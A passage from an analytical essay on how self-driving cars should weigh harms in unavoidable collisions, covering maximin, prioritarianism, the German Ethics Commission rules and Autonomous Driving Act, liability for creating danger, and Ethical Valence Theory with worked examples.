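In reply to Rawls, John Harsanyi agreed that people should choose without knowing who they are, but argued that they should assume an equal chance of being anyone and maximize their expected outcome. This leads to the action with the highest average outcome. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the 21 people would have an 86% chance of survival under X and 12% under Y, so it is hard to see why they would choose Y.

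Leben illustrates the dispute with six people who can either get 10 units each or let one of them have 120 while the rest get nothing. Harsanyi's rule favors the gamble because it averages 20 units per person instead of 10, while maximin favors equal shares because the worst-off person gets 10 units instead of none. Leben accepts that self-interested people should maximize expected value when they know the odds. But he follows Rawls in making the veil "thick", so that they don't know how many people are in each position. As far as they know, their chance of getting nothing could be one in six, five in six or almost 100%. Leben argues that without probabilities, the safest choice is to raise the minimum.

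The case for protecting whoever is worst off depends on how people's places are assigned. Cousins (2023), in *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning*, turns the original position into a game in which one player designs a world and an opponent then decides who in that world the designer will be. The opponent always picks the worst place, so the designer should make that place as good as possible. If a fair lottery assigned the places, the designer should instead make them as good as possible on average. A lottery seems closer to what road users face, since no opponent picks their place in a crash, although the lottery isn't a fair one because some people cycle every day and others never do.

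A car can also count the people in front of it, so a designer needs a reason to ignore the count. Leben's reason is that people who know the odds might gamble on not being in a minority, such as disabled people, and agree to rules that neglect it. That is a real danger when people choose a society's institutions, but it is less clear that hiding the numbers helps anyone in the choice between X and Y. Leben's move to leximin makes ignoring the count harder to justify, because leximin counts people when their losses are equal. He explains that equal suffering is worse for many than for one, whoever you turn out to be, whereas adding would let the happiness of many outweigh one person's suffering. This justifies the tie-break, but it doesn't explain why a difference of a tenth of a percentage point should make the number of people irrelevant.

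Daskal (2015), in *Original Position Models, Trade-offs and Continuity*, traces the disagreement to continuity, one of the axioms of expected utility theory. If A is better than B and B is better than C, continuity requires that some gamble between A and C be as good as B. Keeling's critique uses a close relative of this axiom, the Archimedean property, which implies that a gamble between A and C is better than B if the chance of C is small enough. Most people accept such gambles. According to figures Leben cites, 210 of the three billion people who flew on commercial flights in one year died, or about 7 in 100 million, and people still fly. Someone who followed maximin in their own life would stay at home. Leben thinks people may take whatever risks they like with their own lives, and he reserves maximin for choices between people. The comparison is still awkward for Leben, because a person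 behind the veil is choosing for themselves.

Leben also has an argument for maximin that doesn't depend on the veil. He thinks morality exists to get self-interested people to cooperate, and that adding up benefits can fail to do this. In one of his games, two players get 2 each if they cooperate, but if one exploits the other, the exploiter gets 1,000 and the victim gets nothing. Exploitation produces the larger total, but maximin favors cooperation because the worse-off player gets 2 instead of nothing.

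This is a good reason not to let totals alone decide how people live together, but it supports maximin less well in collisions. If every road user is equally likely to be any of the 21 people, a policy of choosing X makes everyone safer in advance, and self-interested people would all agree to it. Only someone who expects to be the one person unusually often would have reason to object. Nyholm groups Leben with Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller, who also argue from a hypothetical agreement but arrive at a different rule. Gogoll and Müller hold that everyone has a selfish reason to want all cars to use the settings that give people the best chance of surviving a crash.

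### Between the sum and the minimum

Prioritarianism gives the worst off some priority, but not the absolute priority that Rawls gives them. A prioritarian planner converts each person's prospect to a score using a curve that rises steeply at the bottom and flattens toward the top, then adds the scores. An improvement therefore counts for more if it goes to someone badly off, but enough improvements to other people can outweigh it.

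The square root is a simple curve of this kind. Action X scores √0.10 + 20 × √0.90, or about 19.3, and action Y scores √0.11 + 20 × √0.12, or about 7.3, so the planner picks X. Its choice sometimes differs from the one that maximizes the sum of survival chances. Suppose a car can raise one person's chance of survival from 10% to 20% by lowering another's from 90% to 75%. This lowers the sum by 5 percentage points, but the planner would still do it, because the first person's score rises by about 0.13 and the second person's falls by only about 0.08.

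The table applies five curves and maximin to both examples. In the formulas, s is a person's chance of survival or, in the two-option example, 1 minus the expected harm. The last column shows how much an extra percentage point is worth to someone at 10% compared with someone at 90%.

| Curve | Two-option example | X or Y | Extra weight at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| s (plain sum) | Swerve | X | 1 |
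| √s | Swerve | X | 3 |
| log s | Swerve | X | 9 |
| −1/s | Go straight | X | 81 |
| −1/s¹⁸ | Go straight | Y | More than a billion billion |
| Maximin | Go straight | Y | No limit |

A curve slightly steeper than the logarithm changes the decision in the two-option example. The planner picks Y only if the curve is so steep that hardly anyone could defend the weight it implies. A designer can therefore give the worst off high priority and still avoid Leben's most extreme results. But the table gives no reason to prefer a weight of 3 to one of 9, and the difference will matter in some collisions.

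One could ask people how many percentage points they would take from someone with a 90% chance of survival to give one point to someone with a 10% chance, and fit a curve to the answers. That would describe people's opinions without showing that those opinions are right. One could also derive the curve from the caution of people behind the veil, but Harsanyi's argument makes this difficult. In the example above, someone equally likely to be either person has a 50% chance of survival if the car leaves things alone and a 47.5% chance if it helps the worse-off person. Someone who cared only about their own survival would therefore tell the car not to help.

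Buchak, in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, accepts much of Harsanyi's framework but uses a theory of rational choice that allows more caution. The result is relative prioritarianism, which gives more weight to whoever is worse off than others, however well off they are in absolute terms. Suppose the worse off of two people always gets a weight of 3/4 and the better off 1/4. An extra percentage point then counts three times as much for the worse-off person, whether the two have chances of 10% and 90% or of 80% and 90%. With the square root, the ratio is also 3 in the first case but only about 1.06 in the second. Weithman, in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, objects to Buchak's use of Harsanyi's assumption that everyone should reason as if they had an equal chance of being anyone. Without that assumption, we can no longer infer how to weigh people against one another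 from caution about a known gamble.

The designer must also decide whether to apply the curve to people's prospects or to their final outcomes. If the only possible outcomes are survival (1) and death (0), applying the curve to outcomes has no effect, because the square roots of 1 and 0 are still 1 and 0. The planner then minimizes expected deaths. The curve does have an effect on outcomes when injuries differ in severity. In the two-option example, a pedestrian who is hit ends up at 0.4 and a passenger who is hit ends up at 0. Taking square roots of the outcomes before averaging gives 2.63 for going straight and 2.50 for swerving, so the car goes straight. Taking square roots of the prospects gives 2.67 for going straight and 2.71 for swerving, so the car swerves.

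## Which differences between people may count: the German rules

Leben's algorithm and the sums before it look only at what each person stands to lose. They leave out who the people are and how they came to be in danger. In 2016, Germany's transport minister appointed 14 experts to decide, among other things, whether a self-driving car may take such facts into account. The group included philosophers, lawyers, a Catholic bishop and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen, and its chair was Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, in *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), set out 20 rules. Rule 9 covers unavoidable accidents and has four parts:

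- Cars must not distinguish between people by personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution.
- Nobody may offset victims against one another.
- General programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable".
- People who take part in creating the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who don't.

The ban on personal features rules out some of the weights described earlier. For example, a car may not choose whom to hit by counting lost life-years or QALYs, because those totals depend on people's age and health.

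Rule 7 requires cars to accept damage to property or animals if this prevents injury to a person. In Kauppinen's case, it therefore favors protecting the cyclist's arm over the thousand parked cars. The Ethics Commission admits that the rule can lead to bad outcomes, because damaging property could spill oil from a road tanker or cut off a city's power. It adopted the rule anyway, mainly because engineers can implement it now and it should prevent harm in most cases.

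### Fewer victims without offsetting

The ban on offsetting victims appears to conflict with the permission to reduce injuries. If a car must hit either one person or two, a program that reduces injuries will make it hit the one, and that seems to be what offsetting means.

The Ethics Commission tries to reconcile them by pointing out that a manufacturer writes the program before anyone knows who the victims will be. If the program lowers the risk to every road user equally, it is in the interest of everyone, including the people it later harms. The Commission compares this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people whom nobody can identify beforehand.

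Suppose a car must hit either two people standing together or one standing apart, anyone it hits will die, and each of the three is equally likely to be the one standing apart. If the car picks a side at random, each person has a 1 in 2 chance of dying. If it always hits the single person, each has a 1 in 3 chance, so all three should prefer that program.

The argument depends on the program lowering everyone's risk equally, which is unlikely on real roads. If someone is the lone person in 80% of these cases, perhaps because they cycle to work, their risk would rise from 50% under a random choice to 80% under the program. The program is worse than a random choice for anyone who is alone in more than half of these cases. The comparison with vaccination is also imperfect, since no doctor redirects a side effect from two patients to a third.

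Though its argument seems to support a different conclusion, the Ethics Commission says that nobody may sacrifice one person to save several, and that it is wrong "without exception" for an automated vehicle to kill or seriously injure someone. It adds that a manufacturer that has done everything reasonable to make its cars safe isn't liable for such a wrong, just as it isn't liable for every death caused by an airbag.

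The ban on offsetting is based on the German Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006). That ruling struck down a law allowing the armed forces to shoot down a hijacked aircraft if someone meant to use it to kill people. The Court held that shooting down innocent passengers and crew would treat them as mere objects in an operation to save others. It rejected the argument that they would die anyway, because the constitution protects each life equally, however long it has left. It also dismissed as a fiction the idea that passengers consent to this by boarding. The state has a duty to protect people on the ground, but only by constitutional means.

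The Ethics Commission thinks its case differs from that of the aviation law because a programmer doesn't know who the victims will be. But parliament didn't know either when it passed the law, since any citizen might have ended up on board a hijacked plane or on the ground. If ignorance of the victims' identities justifies the car's program, it should have gone some way toward justifying the law that the Court struck down.

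Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, draws a better distinction. Shooting down an airliner deliberately kills people who are almost certain to die, while a car usually chooses between different chances of injury. This difference is real, but it shrinks as the chance of death approaches certainty. Uncertainty also counted against the aviation law, because the German Federal Constitutional Court found it especially unacceptable to kill innocent people when the minister giving the order might have misjudged the situation.

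The Ethics Commission also considers cases where several people are already in imminent danger and the only question is how many will survive. For example, a car might be heading for three people but be able to steer so that it hits only one of them. The members thought it reasonable to save as many people as possible in such cases, but they couldn't fully agree and asked for more research.

Together, these passages support a fairly narrow permission. A manufacturer may program its cars to brake earlier or drive more slowly, because this reduces injuries without putting anyone new in danger. Perhaps it may also program them to choose among people already in the car's path. If the car would have to steer toward someone who was safe, the vaccination argument supports doing so, but the ban on offsetting forbids it. The report doesn't resolve this conflict.

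A similar case in German criminal law dates from 1951, when the lawyer Hans Welzel imagined a railway official who diverts a runaway freight car away from a crowded passenger train and onto a siding, where it kills three workers. Welzel thought the official wasn't culpable. The Ethics Commission likewise says that a driver who kills one person to save others acts unlawfully but not necessarily culpably. Kirchmair warns against using such cases as a model for programming, because a court that excuses one person after an emergency isn't recommending that every car be programmed in advance to make the same choice.

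### What became binding

Parliament turned some of this into law in the Autonomous Driving Act of July 2021. The Act requires a self-driving vehicle to have an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce damage. If every available option would harm some legally protected interest, the system must take the importance of those interests into account and give human life the highest priority. If every option would endanger someone's life, the system must not weight lives by personal characteristics. The Library of Congress (2021) reports that, according to the government's explanatory memorandum, these requirements take account of the Ethics Commission's findings.

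Parliament left out the rest of rule 9. As Kirchmair notes, the Act contains neither a general ban on offsetting victims nor a duty to protect the larger number. Kriebitz, Max and Lütge (2022), in *The German Act on Autonomous Driving*, find it plausible that the Act follows the Constitutional Court's position against offsetting, but call for a clear statement. *Autonomous vehicles law and regulation in Germany*, a guide by the law firm CMS, notes that the law doesn't explicitly prohibit quantitative assessments.

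A government ordinance of June 2022 added a rule for cases where a car can protect its occupants' lives only by endangering the lives of other people. The car must not give those other people's protection a lower priority. Kirchmair calls this the "Mercedes rule" because it responded to a statement by a Mercedes official. According to *All things equal* (Milford, Malgir and colleagues, 2025), the company had announced that it would put the safety of its cars' occupants first.

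The 2021 Act's rules on accident avoidance were still in force in the federal justice ministry's text of the Road Traffic Act, as amended to May 2026. That text requires the transport ministry to evaluate the 2021 Act after the end of 2023 and, if necessary, again by 2030. It specifically mentions the effects on the industry, data protection and the results of test drives, but not choices between victims.

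In 2019, the European Commission formed an independent group of experts on the ethics of self-driving cars. Their 20 recommendations, published in Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues' *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020), cover dilemmas, a culture of responsibility, and public education about data and algorithms. According to Kirchmair, the experts doubted that a car could easily switch from ordinary risk reduction to a separate program for dilemmas. They therefore didn't prescribe an answer for every dilemma and recommended involving the public instead.

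Kirchmair considers this general approach inadequate because a programmer needs numbers and the German law provides none. He also argues that the European Convention on Human Rights, unlike the German constitution, does not forbid a program that protects the larger group.

### The weights that remain open

The table compares the 2017 rules with the binding law.

| What might carry a weight | Ethics Commission's rules | Act and ordinance |
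|---|---|---|
| Property against people | People first | Human life first, otherwise by importance |
| Age, sex or constitution | No distinction | No weighting when lives are at risk |
| Number of people | Reducing injuries may be justifiable, offsetting is forbidden | No explicit rule |
| Passengers against others | Risk creators must not sacrifice the uninvolved | Others must not rank below passengers |
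| Severity of injury | Death is worse than injury, but no figures | No figures |
| Fault | No explicit weight | No explicit rule |

In the two-option example, a car that adds up harms goes straight if its passenger's weight is above the switching weight of 1.2. A manufacturer might want to set that weight at 1.3, but the ordinance forbids this if the pedestrians' injuries could kill them. The passenger's weight can then be at most 1, so the car has to swerve. A manufacturer could instead choose maximin, which treats everyone alike and makes the car go straight. The Act doesn't clearly exclude either method, so two lawful cars could make opposite choices in the same emergency.

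The severity scale is open too. A manufacturer could use the US transport department's fractions or Pickering and Burnham's much steeper curve.

The ban on personal characteristics leaves a gap, because age can affect a car's decision through its predictions of harm, even if age carries no weight. Suppose a car must hit one of two people, and the impact would kill a 30-year-old with a probability of 20% and a 75-year-old with a probability of 50%. A car that weights them equally but uses these predictions will always hit the younger person. A car that ignores age will assign each a risk of 35% and might toss a coin. The Ethics Commission's wording, which bans any distinction by physical constitution, seems to require the second car. The Act bans only weighting, which leaves more room for the first. Tossing a coin would raise the average risk of death in such a case from 20% to 35%.

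### Responsibility for the danger

The German Federal Constitutional Court did accept one difference between people. It held that shooting down a hijacked plane doesn't violate human dignity if everyone on board is an attacker, because this treats the attackers as responsible for the consequences of their own decisions, and they can save themselves at any time by giving up their plan. The law allowing such shootdowns was void even in these cases, because the federal parliament lacked the power to pass it. Few people in traffic are attackers, but many create danger through carelessness.

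Kauppinen explores this with two cases. In the first, Tom, Dick and Harry are racing each other home from a party when they jump over a wall and land in front of Ricky's truck. She can't brake in time and can miss them only by steering onto the footpath, where Sven is walking back to work after lunch. In the second, Abe, Ben and Constantine are running the Stockholm marathon and have good reason to believe the route is closed to traffic. Misleading signs send them off course, and they jump over a barrier into the path of Billy's car. Billy can miss them only by steering toward Ned, who is also walking back from lunch.

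The number of people at risk is the same in both cases. Kauppinen thinks Ricky must not steer toward Sven, because the three men's recklessness created the danger. Kauppinen also thinks Billy should steer toward Ned, because nobody in that case is at fault and harming one person is better than harming three.

Kauppinen explains the difference by liability. A person is liable to a harm if they have forfeited their right against it by something they have done, so that the harm doesn't wrong them. Being liable to a harm is different from deserving it. Tom, Dick and Harry are just young men having fun, and they don't deserve to suffer. Ricky should miss everyone if she can, and the men's liability matters only because somebody has to bear the risk.

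In Kauppinen's account, people are liable in an accident if it is possible to shift the risk to them and they meet three conditions:

- They were in a position to know that their action might create a dangerous situation, with a risk too large to neglect.
- They could have acted differently without unreasonable cost to themselves or others.
- They acted voluntarily.

The marathon runners fail the first condition. If Tom, Dick and Harry had been fleeing a terrorist attack, they would have failed the second.

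The main argument for this view is fairness. The reckless runners took a gamble and lost, while Sven took no gamble that he could reasonably have recognized. Kauppinen tests the idea by giving the pedestrian a shield that can deflect the vehicle. It would be permissible for Sven to send the truck back toward the three runners, but not for them to use a shield to send it toward him. Nor would it be permissible for Ned to deflect the car toward the marathon runners.

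Kauppinen argues that walking on a footpath doesn't make anyone liable, even though vehicles sometimes leave the road, because nothing is completely safe and the risk is negligible. This seems right for Sven, but many cases will fall between his and a clear gamble, such as that of a pedestrian who steps out slightly early at a crossing.

A weighted sum captures the view only roughly. If everyone hit will die, the truck stays on course as long as each reckless runner's weight is below 1/3. With thirty runners, the weight would have to be below 1/30. Kauppinen's principle is less sensitive to numbers, because a presumptive duty to shift risk to liable people takes priority over minimizing harm. But other considerations, such as preventing a catastrophe, can override that duty, and he also wants risk distributed to reflect how responsible each person is. He doesn't say how many slightly careless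 people would outweigh one innocent person, so a programmer would have to decide.

### The car's own user

The same reasoning applies to a careful user of a self-driving car. In another of Kauppinen's examples, Jerry keeps his car well maintained, but a freak event sends it off the road toward Janey, who is sunbathing in a park. The car can hit her or crash into a ravine with Jerry inside. Jerry has done nothing wrong, but he chose an activity he knew could endanger others, and Janey didn't. Kauppinen concludes that manufacturers should program cars to put more of the risk on their users by default.

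Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin argue that someone like Jerry isn't responsible, because he did the same as every other user and was simply unlucky. Kauppinen replies that bad luck may remove blame without removing liability.

Because Jerry's responsibility is slight, Kauppinen suggests a lottery in which the car risks Jerry's life with a probability of 4/5 and Janey's with a probability of 1/5. An ordinary weight can't produce this division, because if both would suffer the same injury, any weight on Jerry below 1 sends the car into the ravine every time. In the two-option example, swerving with a probability of 4/5 would give the passenger an expected harm of 0.40 and each pedestrian 0.06, for a total of 0.52, slightly more than the 0.50 from always swerving.

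This default goes further than German law, which requires only that outsiders not rank below passengers. It is also hard to reconcile with the Ethics Commission's view that nobody may require a car's user to sacrifice their own life for others. The Commission's report gives the example of a car on a hillside road that detects children playing ahead. A human driver could choose to go over the cliff to save them, but a programmer would be making that choice for someone else. The Commission also repeats that people involved in traffic risks must not sacrifice the uninvolved. In Jerry's case, the car can follow both principles only if letting it continue toward Janey doesn't count as sacrificing her.

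Kauppinen accepts that a human driver in Jerry's position might be allowed not to steer into the ravine, because people may give their own lives some priority. A programmer's own life isn't at stake, so the programmer should treat Jerry and Janey as a neutral third party would. The programmer also isn't demanding Jerry's certain death, since Jerry accepts only a tiny chance of dying when he gets into the car. Like the vaccination argument, this reasoning judges the program by the risk before the trip rather than at the moment of the emergency.

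The argument works less well for passengers who had little choice. A child in the back seat didn't decide to travel by car, and a disabled person may have no other way to get to work. Perhaps neither is liable under Kauppinen's conditions, so a car would need information about who is inside and why.

### What a car can know about fault

It would be even harder for a car to judge people outside it. In both of Kauppinen's main cases, three men jump over an obstacle and land in the road. In one, Billy works out from the men's clothes and what he knows about the marathon that they are lost runners. In the other, Ricky guesses from the men's appearance and the time of year that they are drunk students. Kauppinen doubts that cars will be able to pick up such clues in the near future.

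A simple calculation shows how confident the car would need to be. Suppose an innocent person has a weight of 1 and a reckless runner a weight of 0.2, and everyone hit will die. Steering onto the footpath costs 1. If q is the probability that the runners are reckless, staying on course costs:

3 × (0.2q + 1 − q) = 3 − 2.4q

This is less than 1 only if q is above about 83%. Even if reckless people's lives were given no weight, the car would have to be more than two-thirds sure that the runners were reckless. When in doubt, it should therefore treat them as innocent, which in these cases means steering toward the man on the footpath.

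Under the German rules, cars must ignore age and mental constitution, but both help determine responsibility. A six-year-old who runs into the road isn't responsible in the way most adults would be, and neither is someone with dementia. A car would have to consider these facts to judge fault properly, or it would sometimes treat a child as a reckless adult.

Kauppinen considers two compromises. Society could accept some unfair deaths so that fewer people die overall, or it could require human drivers wherever collisions with other people are likely. He expects human drivers to have more accidents but to spare some innocent people whom a machine would hit.

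Engineers could also replace responsibility with something a car can detect, such as whether a pedestrian is crossing against a red light. A later section describes a planner that includes a responsibility term. It is unclear whether German law allows this substitution because, as Kriebitz and colleagues point out, the Act doesn't say whether breaking a traffic rule counts as a personal characteristic. It probably shouldn't, since breaking a rule is something a person does on one occasion. But a broken rule is only weak evidence of fault, as with the marathon runners, who were also in the wrong place.

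Many people who work on these cars nevertheless give rule-breaking considerable weight. Milford and colleagues interviewed 46 experts, 33 of whom had direct experience of developing automated vehicles. In one scenario the interviewers described, a car comes around a blind bend and must hit one of two pedestrians. In another, a car must either crash into a fallen boulder, killing its occupant, or swerve onto the pavement and kill a pedestrian. The interviewers then changed details, such as the number of people or whether someone was on the wrong side of the road, and asked whether the expert's answer changed.

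Seventeen experts cited saving more lives as a reason. Ten said obeying the rules mattered most, and ten cited who bore the most responsibility or risk. One would program the car to hit "the person that's doing something illegal". Another objected to the concept of jaywalking itself, calling it deeply unethical because it takes public space away from the public. In the boulder case, eight experts maintained that the occupant had accepted the risks of traveling and the pedestrian hadn't, even when the interviewers changed the details. One of the 46 experts extended this to children because their parents had chosen to put them in the vehicle. Three experts insisted on protecting the occupant.

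These figures can't show whether experts care more about rules or numbers, because the interviewers adapted their follow-up questions to each person's answers. Most of the experts also came from Western countries. The interviews do show that people who build these systems disagree about what makes someone responsible. Those who would hit the person on the wrong side of the road mostly considered that person at fault just for being there, while Kauppinen would ask why the person was there.

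Milford and colleagues also read the German code as assigning more risk to a pedestrian who crosses on red, which Rule 9 doesn't state. The rule protects people who are not involved in creating traffic risks, but sets no penalty for those who are.

### The motorcyclist with the helmet

Responsibility for a danger is different from responsibility for one's own safety, and Goodall's thought experiment about two motorcyclists shows why this matters. Suppose a car must hit one of them, and the injury would rate 0.5 for the rider with a helmet and 0.8 for the rider without. A car that minimizes harm hits the rider with the helmet. To change that, a designer would have to weight this rider's injury more than 1.6 times as heavily as the other's. Giving extra weight to vulnerable people would favor the rider without a helmet even more.

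Kauppinen's account doesn't clearly solve this problem. Riding without a helmet doesn't create the emergency, so it doesn't make the rider liable. But the idea of fairness behind the account seems to apply. Choosing to ride without a helmet adds 0.3 to the harm that a collision would cause, and the car then puts the whole risk on someone who took more care.

One solution is to calculate each rider's injury as if both were wearing helmets. Both would then count as 0.5, and the car could choose between them at random. The actual expected harm would rise from 0.50 to 0.65, because the car would hit the rider without a helmet half the time. A designer who thinks the helmeted rider has a complaint should be willing to accept some increase in expected harm, though not necessarily one this large.

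Some differences in protection should still count, however. Pedestrians are not careless for lacking a car's protection, and they pose little danger to others. The driver of a heavy car is better protected partly because of the car's mass, which also makes it more dangerous to others. Putting more risk on that driver fits Kauppinen's reasoning, since the driver's choice increases the danger. A helmet protects its wearer without endangering anyone, so wearing one is not a similar reason to put more risk on the rider.

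## Ethical Valence Theory: ranking road users before comparing harms

The German rules forbid cars to distinguish between people by age or other personal features. Around the same time, a French project called AVEthics was developing a method that can make such distinctions. In *Ethics in the design of automated vehicles*, which sets out the project's early plan, Dogan, Chatila and colleagues proposed giving everyone and everything on the road a numerical value. The car would get a special "self" value, because a car carrying people may not share "an ethics of self-sacrifice". They took the word "valence" from a 1938 study of driving, where it means roughly how hazardous a possible action is.

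In *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2020) use ranks in place of the earlier values and call the result Ethical Valence Theory. Everyone near the car has a claim not to be harmed, and the worse the injury they would suffer, the stronger the claim. Each person also has a valence, which ranks how important society thinks it is to protect them. A "moral profile" is the rule for deciding which claim prevails.

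Claims are supposed to represent what morality requires, and valences what the public will accept. Evans and colleagues keep the two separate because they don't trust either on its own. Most moral theories conflict with what people expect of a car, and those expectations can reflect prejudice or selfishness. Ethical Valence Theory applies only when every action available to the car would lead to a collision; otherwise, an ordinary planner controls the car.

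### From a change of speed to a claim

The size of a harm depends on how abruptly a collision changes someone's speed:

harm = c × |speed after − speed before|

Speeds are in meters per second and have a direction, so a car thrown backward changes speed by more than one that stops. The vulnerability constant, c, reflects how easily a change in speed injures this kind of road user.

When two vehicles collide, the program treats them as sticking together and calculates their common speed from the conservation of momentum. The lighter vehicle's speed changes more, so its occupants suffer more harm. In the worked example, a BMW X5 of about 2.1 tonnes and a Citroën C-Zero half as heavy approach each other at 14.9 meters a second. The BMW's speed changes by about 5.1 meters a second and the Citroën's by about 9.8. A pedestrian is so light that the program treats a car that hits one as not slowing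 down. It therefore counts no harm to the car's passengers, so a car programmed to put its passengers first will always hit a pedestrian rather than a wall.

The profiles also need thresholds for when a risk counts as severe. Most are set at a 10% chance of an injury rated MAIS3+ (serious or worse).

| Collision | Threshold (m/s) | Threshold (km/h) |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 6.94 | 25 |
| Vehicle, frontal | 7.78 | 28 |
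| Vehicle, rear | 10.56 | 38 |
| Vehicle, driver's side | 5.56 | 20 |
| Vehicle, passenger's side | 6.39 | 23 |

Hitting a wall counts as a frontal collision. The pedestrian figure comes from a study with a stricter definition of severe injury, an Injury Severity Score above 9. A single injury coded 3 doesn't meet that threshold.

### Six ranks and two profiles

Evans and colleagues leave open which features should determine a valence. Their sample ranking uses age and type of road user, with child pedestrians highest, followed by elderly pedestrians, child passengers, elderly passengers, adult pedestrians and adult passengers. They based this ranking on survey evidence that people in Western countries prefer to spare the young and the vulnerable. A group's rank depends on how many high-ranking people it contains, so a car with a child and an elderly person outranks one with a child and a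 younger adult.

They describe two profiles:

- Risk-averse altruism protects the highest-ranked road user, as long as the risk to the car's own passengers isn't severe.
- Threshold egoism protects the car's own passengers, as long as the risk to anyone who outranks them isn't severe.

Both profiles give passengers some special standing. Evans and colleagues think passengers can reasonably expect this, since they may see the car as acting on their behalf.

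### A child, a wall and another car

In the example, the BMW carries a child and two adults, and the oncoming Citroën carries a child and an elderly person. The BMW can swerve left into the Citroën, go straight into a child on foot, or swerve right into a wall. The child on foot ranks first, the Citroën second and the BMW third.

The car may fail to carry out the action it chooses. Going straight succeeds with a probability of 0.8, and each of the two neighboring collisions happens instead with a probability of 0.1. Swerving either way succeeds with a probability of 0.9. The table gives the expected harms when both vehicles start at 15 meters a second (54 km/h) and when both start at half that speed.

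| Starting speed | Action | BMW | Citroën | Child on foot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m/s | Hit the Citroën | 7.9 | 15.1 | 1.6 |
| 15 m/s | Hit the child | 2.5 | 1.7 | 12.6 |
| 15 m/s | Hit the wall | 14.2 | 0 | 1.6 |
| 7.5 m/s | Hit the Citroën | 4.6 | 9.8 | 0.6 |
| 7.5 m/s | Hit the child | 1.1 | 1.1 | 4.5 |
| 7.5 m/s | Hit the wall | 5.5 | 0 | 0.6 |

The published figures for the BMW are slightly lower when it swerves (7.02 and 12.64 at the higher speed) because they are based on a probability of 0.8 instead of 0.9, but the choices are the same with either probability.

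At 15 meters a second, every collision is above its threshold. Under the altruist profile, the BMW stops protecting the child and minimizes the harm to its own passengers, so it hits the child. Under the egoist profile, it stops protecting its passengers, because the child and the people in the Citroën outrank them and face a severe risk. It minimizes the harm to those people, so it hits the wall.

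At 7.5 meters a second, the car would hit the child at 5.6 meters a second or the wall at 6.1, both below the thresholds for severe risk. Under the altruist profile, the car hits the wall, because it can now protect the child without a severe risk to the passengers. Under the egoist profile, it hits the child, because it can protect the passengers without a severe risk to the child.

The names "altruist" and "egoist" are therefore misleading. The altruist car spares the child when the child would probably escape serious injury and runs the child over when the danger is greatest. The egoist car does the reverse. Each profile favors one side only while this does little harm to the other side. Once that harm becomes severe, the profile switches completely, with no compromise in between. Evans and colleagues accept that this is extreme and that countless intermediate rules are possible.

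### Two thresholds, 3 km/h apart

If the car would reach the child or the wall at the same speed, and we ignore the Citroën, the thresholds produce three zones.

| Impact speed | Altruist profile | Egoist profile |
|---|---|---|
| Below 25 km/h | Wall | Child |
| 25 to 28 km/h | Wall | Wall |
| Above 28 km/h | Child | Wall |

A tenth of a second of hard braking can take a car from one end of the middle zone to the other, but the risk of injury changes little. *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States* (Monfort and Mueller, 2024) estimates this risk from 202 crashes involving people aged 16 and over. Its formula gives an average pedestrian in the sample about a 10% chance of serious or fatal injury at 24 km/h and 12% at 26 km/h. That difference is enough to make the egoist car hit the wall instead of the pedestrian.

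Any rule with a cut-off has this problem, and road engineers need cut-offs for some purposes, such as setting speed limits. But these numbers are not exact enough for the job. The vehicle thresholds come from a 2016 paper by Chris Jurewicz and others. In an earlier version, *Proposed vehicle impact speed* (2015), Jurewicz, Sobhani and colleagues rounded their critical speeds to the nearest 5 km/h and called them indicative only. They meant these speeds for designing safer intersections, where an error of 3 km/h matters little.

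Evans and colleagues are also inconsistent about which speed to compare with the threshold. For vehicles, the algorithm they print for the altruist profile uses a vehicle's own change of speed during the crash, as Jurewicz and colleagues did. But the worked example uses the difference between the two road users' speeds before the crash. In the slower head-on collision, that difference is 14.9 meters a second, well above the threshold of 7.78, but the heavy BMW's own speed changes by only 5.1.

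Followed literally, the algorithm counts hitting the Citroën as an acceptable risk for the BMW's passengers. The child's expected harm is 0.6 whether the car hits the Citroën or the wall. The algorithm breaks such ties in favor of the car's own passengers, whose expected harm is 4.6 if it hits the Citroën and 5.5 if it hits the wall. So the altruist car drives into a small oncoming car with another child and an elderly person inside, at an expected harm of 9.8 to them, instead of hitting the wall. The algorithm allows this because it considers only the top-ranked road user and the car itself.

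### Ranking compared with weighting

A rank determines only whose harm the car considers first, whereas a weight sets how much more one person's harm counts than another's. Within the limits set by the thresholds, the priority given by rank is absolute. In the slower case, the altruist car raises its own passengers' expected harm from 1.1 to 5.5 to lower the child's from 4.5 to 0.6. It would accept the same increase to lower the child's from 0.7 to 0.6. A car that minimized a weighted sum of harms would make that second choice only if it counted the child's harm at least 44 times as much as the passengers'.

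For the same reason, there is no switching weight. In the two-option example, suppose everyone is an adult, so the pedestrians outrank the passenger. The passenger could die, which is a severe risk, so the altruist car goes straight. The pedestrians' injuries are severe too, so the egoist car swerves. A hundred more pedestrians wouldn't change either decision. But if the passenger's injury were just below severe, the altruist car would swerve, even if that only spared the pedestrians a bruise.

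Unlike Voorhoeve's rule, Ethical Valence Theory deliberately never adds claims together, however serious they are. Evans and colleagues take the idea of competing claims partly from Voorhoeve and the philosopher Thomas Nagel, but they rule out adding claims because they adopt the restriction from Scanlon's contractualism that a reason for acting must concern a single person. The number of people matters only through the ranking, since two children on foot would presumably outrank one.

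The program departs from this principle because its harm formula produces one number for each vehicle, regardless of how many people are inside. When the figures in the table are simply added, hitting the wall has the lower total at both speeds, 15.8 against 16.7 at the higher speed and 6.0 against 6.7 at the lower. The BMW's switching weight is about 1.08 in the faster case and 1.16 in the slower one. But if each of the BMW's three occupants and each of the Citroën's two counts separately, the totals at the higher speed are 44.2 for the wall and 23.3 for the child, and the car hits the child, as it also does at the lower speed. A designer who gave every vehicle and every pedestrian a weight of 1, apparently treating everyone equally, would be counting each person in the BMW as a third of a person on foot.

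### A constant with no upper limit

The vulnerability constant has the formula:

c = 1 / (1 − P)

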